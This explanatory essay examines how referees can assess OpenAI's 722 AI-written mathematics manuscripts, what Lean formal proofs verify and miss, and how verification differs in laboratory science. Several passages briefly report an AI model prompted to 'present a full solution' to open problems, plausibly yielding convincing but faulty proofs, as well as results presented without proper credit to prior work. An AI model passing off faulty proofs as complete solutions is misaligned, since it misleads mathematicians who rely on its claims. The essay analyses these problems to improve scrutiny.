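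OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof and in others to clarify an assumption or update a citation. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection, but they reflect only the problems that people had noticed by then, so the true error rate could be much higher.

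It isn't clear who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts, citing Scientific American.

Mathematicians have so far judged only a small part of the collection. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof.

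### What Lean checks

To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes a proof in enough detail for a computer to follow. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against fixed logical rules and axioms.

Consider a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, then

*a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*)

Every equals sign in a Lean proof needs a justification. The last one follows from the distributive law, which Lean's users have already proved from the axioms. If the author had written 2(*m* − *n*), Lean would have rejected the proof at that step. It would catch a sign error just as reliably on page 140, after human readers had tired.

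In August, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs. Lean's verdict on the proofs doesn't depend on trusting the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

An invented example shows how a correct proof can miss the problem. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and a famous conjecture holds that there are infinitely many such pairs. Suppose a manuscript claims to prove this, and its Lean file proves the following statement:

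*For every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, with q − p ≤ 2.*

This statement allows *p* and *q* to be the same prime, which is easy to miss. Their difference is then 0, and the statement means only that there is always a larger prime, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would correctly accept the proof, although it has nothing to do with twin primes.

Requiring *p* and *q* to be different doesn't solve the problem, because Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 when the true answer would be negative, so 11 − 17 = 0. An author could take any two primes larger than *N* and call the larger one *p*, and *q* − *p* would again be 0. A safe version would require a prime *p* larger than *N* for which *p* + 2 is also prime.

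A careful mathematician from any field could notice the first mistake, but the second is easy to miss without experience with Lean. In advanced work, the statement may also rely on long chains of definitions, and a specialist has to check that these match the field's own. One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about "Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", and most mathematicians would struggle to judge whether a formal definition of that phrase was correct.

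### What is left for a referee

A referee also has to know which version of a problem an author has solved. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the same model had solved a problem about the equations that describe fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always flows smoothly. Statements C and D say that the flow can break down, but they allow a smooth outside force.

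OpenAI says it proved C and D, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, so Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) was fair to the institute's wording. But such a proof need not settle whether a fluid can break down when nothing is pushing it. Someone could explain this difference without being able to prove either result, so interactional expertise may be enough for this part of a referee's job.

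Judging originality requires knowledge of the literature. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although all ten had Lean proofs. Specialists can miss papers too. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had instead found existing solutions unknown to Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open. An AI literature search could therefore help a referee, but somebody still has to decide whether an older paper contains the same idea.

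Lean also can't settle disputes about credit, because a proof can be valid no matter whose ideas it uses. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

Outsiders may find it particularly hard to judge importance. One of the 722 manuscripts concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all have a real part of exactly 1/2. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the new claim as ruling out zeros with a real part above 7/8. The region that mathematicians had previously ruled out gets thinner further up the number plane, while the newly claimed region keeps a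 fixed width. An outsider might miss the importance of this and notice only that 7/8 is still far from 1/2. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who achieved this result would instantly win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Referees also ask whether other people can learn from a proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript is technically correct. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting, but says that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". Rewriting it probably takes contributory expertise, because the writer has to find the ideas that would work on other problems. Experts have done this before for one OpenAI proof. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces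 AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Bloom describes people's part in "discussing, digesting, and improving" it.

Lean checks the individual steps of a proof, which is the part of refereeing that outside reviewers are least able to do. A mathematician with only interactional expertise in a specialty might therefore review a paper usefully if it has a Lean proof and somebody has checked that the formal statement matches the paper's theorem. The referee still has to follow the whole argument if the paper has no Lean proof.

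### The Kepler conjecture

Referees had trouble checking very long proofs even before AI wrote any. In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof consisting of hundreds of pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. They ran a seminar on it and worked on it for about four years. The parts they checked were correct, but they ran out of energy before they could certify all the computer calculations. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led the referees, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. The journal published the paper in 2005 without the full certification it had wanted.

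Hales had meanwhile begun a formal proof, which he and about 20 colleagues completed in 2014 using HOL Light and Isabelle, two programs that do much the same job as Lean. The referees never certified the original proof, but the formal one made that unnecessary.

The formal statement was also short enough for other people to check. In simplified form, it says that for balls of radius 1 that don't overlap,

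number of balls with centres within distance *r* of a given point ≤ π*r*³ ÷ √18 + *c* × *r*²

where *c* stays the same as *r* grows. A sphere of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of one ball, and π ÷ √18 is about 0.74, so the first term is the number of balls that would fill 74% of the sphere. The second term allows for irregularities near its surface. A reader with some school geometry can see that this is Kepler's claim, without understanding any of the proof.

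Formal proofs have since become much quicker to produce. Hales's project took more than a decade, whereas OpenAI says it formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, after spending 88 hours finding it. But Hales had worked on his proof for years and could explain it, while many of OpenAI's manuscripts may contain proofs that nobody can yet explain.

### Deference when no human did the work

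Panel members defer to specialist colleagues, and mathematical referees also defer to authors. A referee who skips a routine calculation assumes that the author has done it and would be embarrassed to get it wrong. An AI model has no reputation to lose, and the people who release its work may not have followed the calculation either. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had come up with some of the questions, and suggested that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

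Reviewers can still defer to a specialist who has read the proof, but finding one for every manuscript would be hard. One specialist spending 20 hours on each of the 722 manuscripts would need 14,440 hours, or about seven working years. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming.

It can also be hard to tell who has vouched for the results. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release them, but that advice is not evidence that the proofs are correct. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the group confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times reports that it has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), in which the group describes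 the release as the start of a process.

The quality of the writing is also a poor guide to the quality of the mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A senior colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. With AI-written machine-learning papers, the worry is that fluent prose will make weak work look strong, but here bad prose could lead a referee to dismiss a correct result. A Lean proof helps because a referee can know that the steps are valid however badly the paper is written.

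For the manuscripts without Lean proofs, reviewers could rely on a measured error rate instead of a person's judgement. If specialists fully checked 50 of these manuscripts, chosen at random, and found no errors, reviewers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of the rest were wrong (0.94⁵⁰ is about 0.05). The sample has to be random because the results OpenAI has already formalised may have been the easiest to check, and so may not represent the rest. Even a low error rate would only indicate how far to trust a typical manuscript, so a mathematician who wanted to build on a particular result would still need to check it.

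The error rate also depends on how OpenAI chose what to release. thezvi quotes a prompt that told the model to "present a full solution" even if a problem was open, which could encourage it to write convincing but faulty proofs. As an invented example, suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote faulty proofs for the rest. If OpenAI's checks let through all the correct proofs and 5% of the faulty ones, 185 of the 485 released proofs, or 38%, would be faulty. If the checks let through only 1% of the faulty ones, the share would be 11%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate how much filtering took place.

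He also advises treating claims that a single AI agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model and replicate its results. That is sensible advice for judging the model's abilities, but the number of attempts doesn't affect whether a formal proof is valid.

### Fields without a proof checker

Laboratory scientists can't replace trust with software the way mathematicians can. Suppose an AI-written paper reports that a drug makes zebrafish regrow heart muscle 30% faster. A computer can recalculate the 30% from the data and check the analysis for mistakes, but it can't prove from axioms that somebody gave the fish the right dose or measured their hearts properly.

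The nearest substitute for Lean is to repeat the experiment, which takes months, requires people with contributory expertise, and gives a less decisive result. If a second laboratory finds no effect, the first may have been wrong, or the second may have handled the fish badly. Collins called this the experimenter's regress in his early work on gravitational waves. Scientists may need to know the correct result to judge whether an experiment was done well, but they need a good experiment to find that result.

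Research done entirely on a computer falls in between. A reviewer can rerun a climate simulation's code and confirm that it produces the published graph, but that doesn't show that the simulation resembles the real climate. A proof checked in Lean leaves a similar gap between the formal statement and the problem people care about. A specialist in mathematics can often check that the two match by reading a page of definitions, while a climate scientist needs years of observations to check a simulation.

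Reviewers who defer to experts in laboratory science therefore still depend on people who were present for the work or can repeat it. If an AI system designs an experiment and technicians carry it out, a reviewer can ask the technicians what they did and inspect their records. If robots do the work, the reviewer would need the instruments' records and someone who knows how those instruments fail. The reviewer could learn little about the records or the instruments from the author's reputation.
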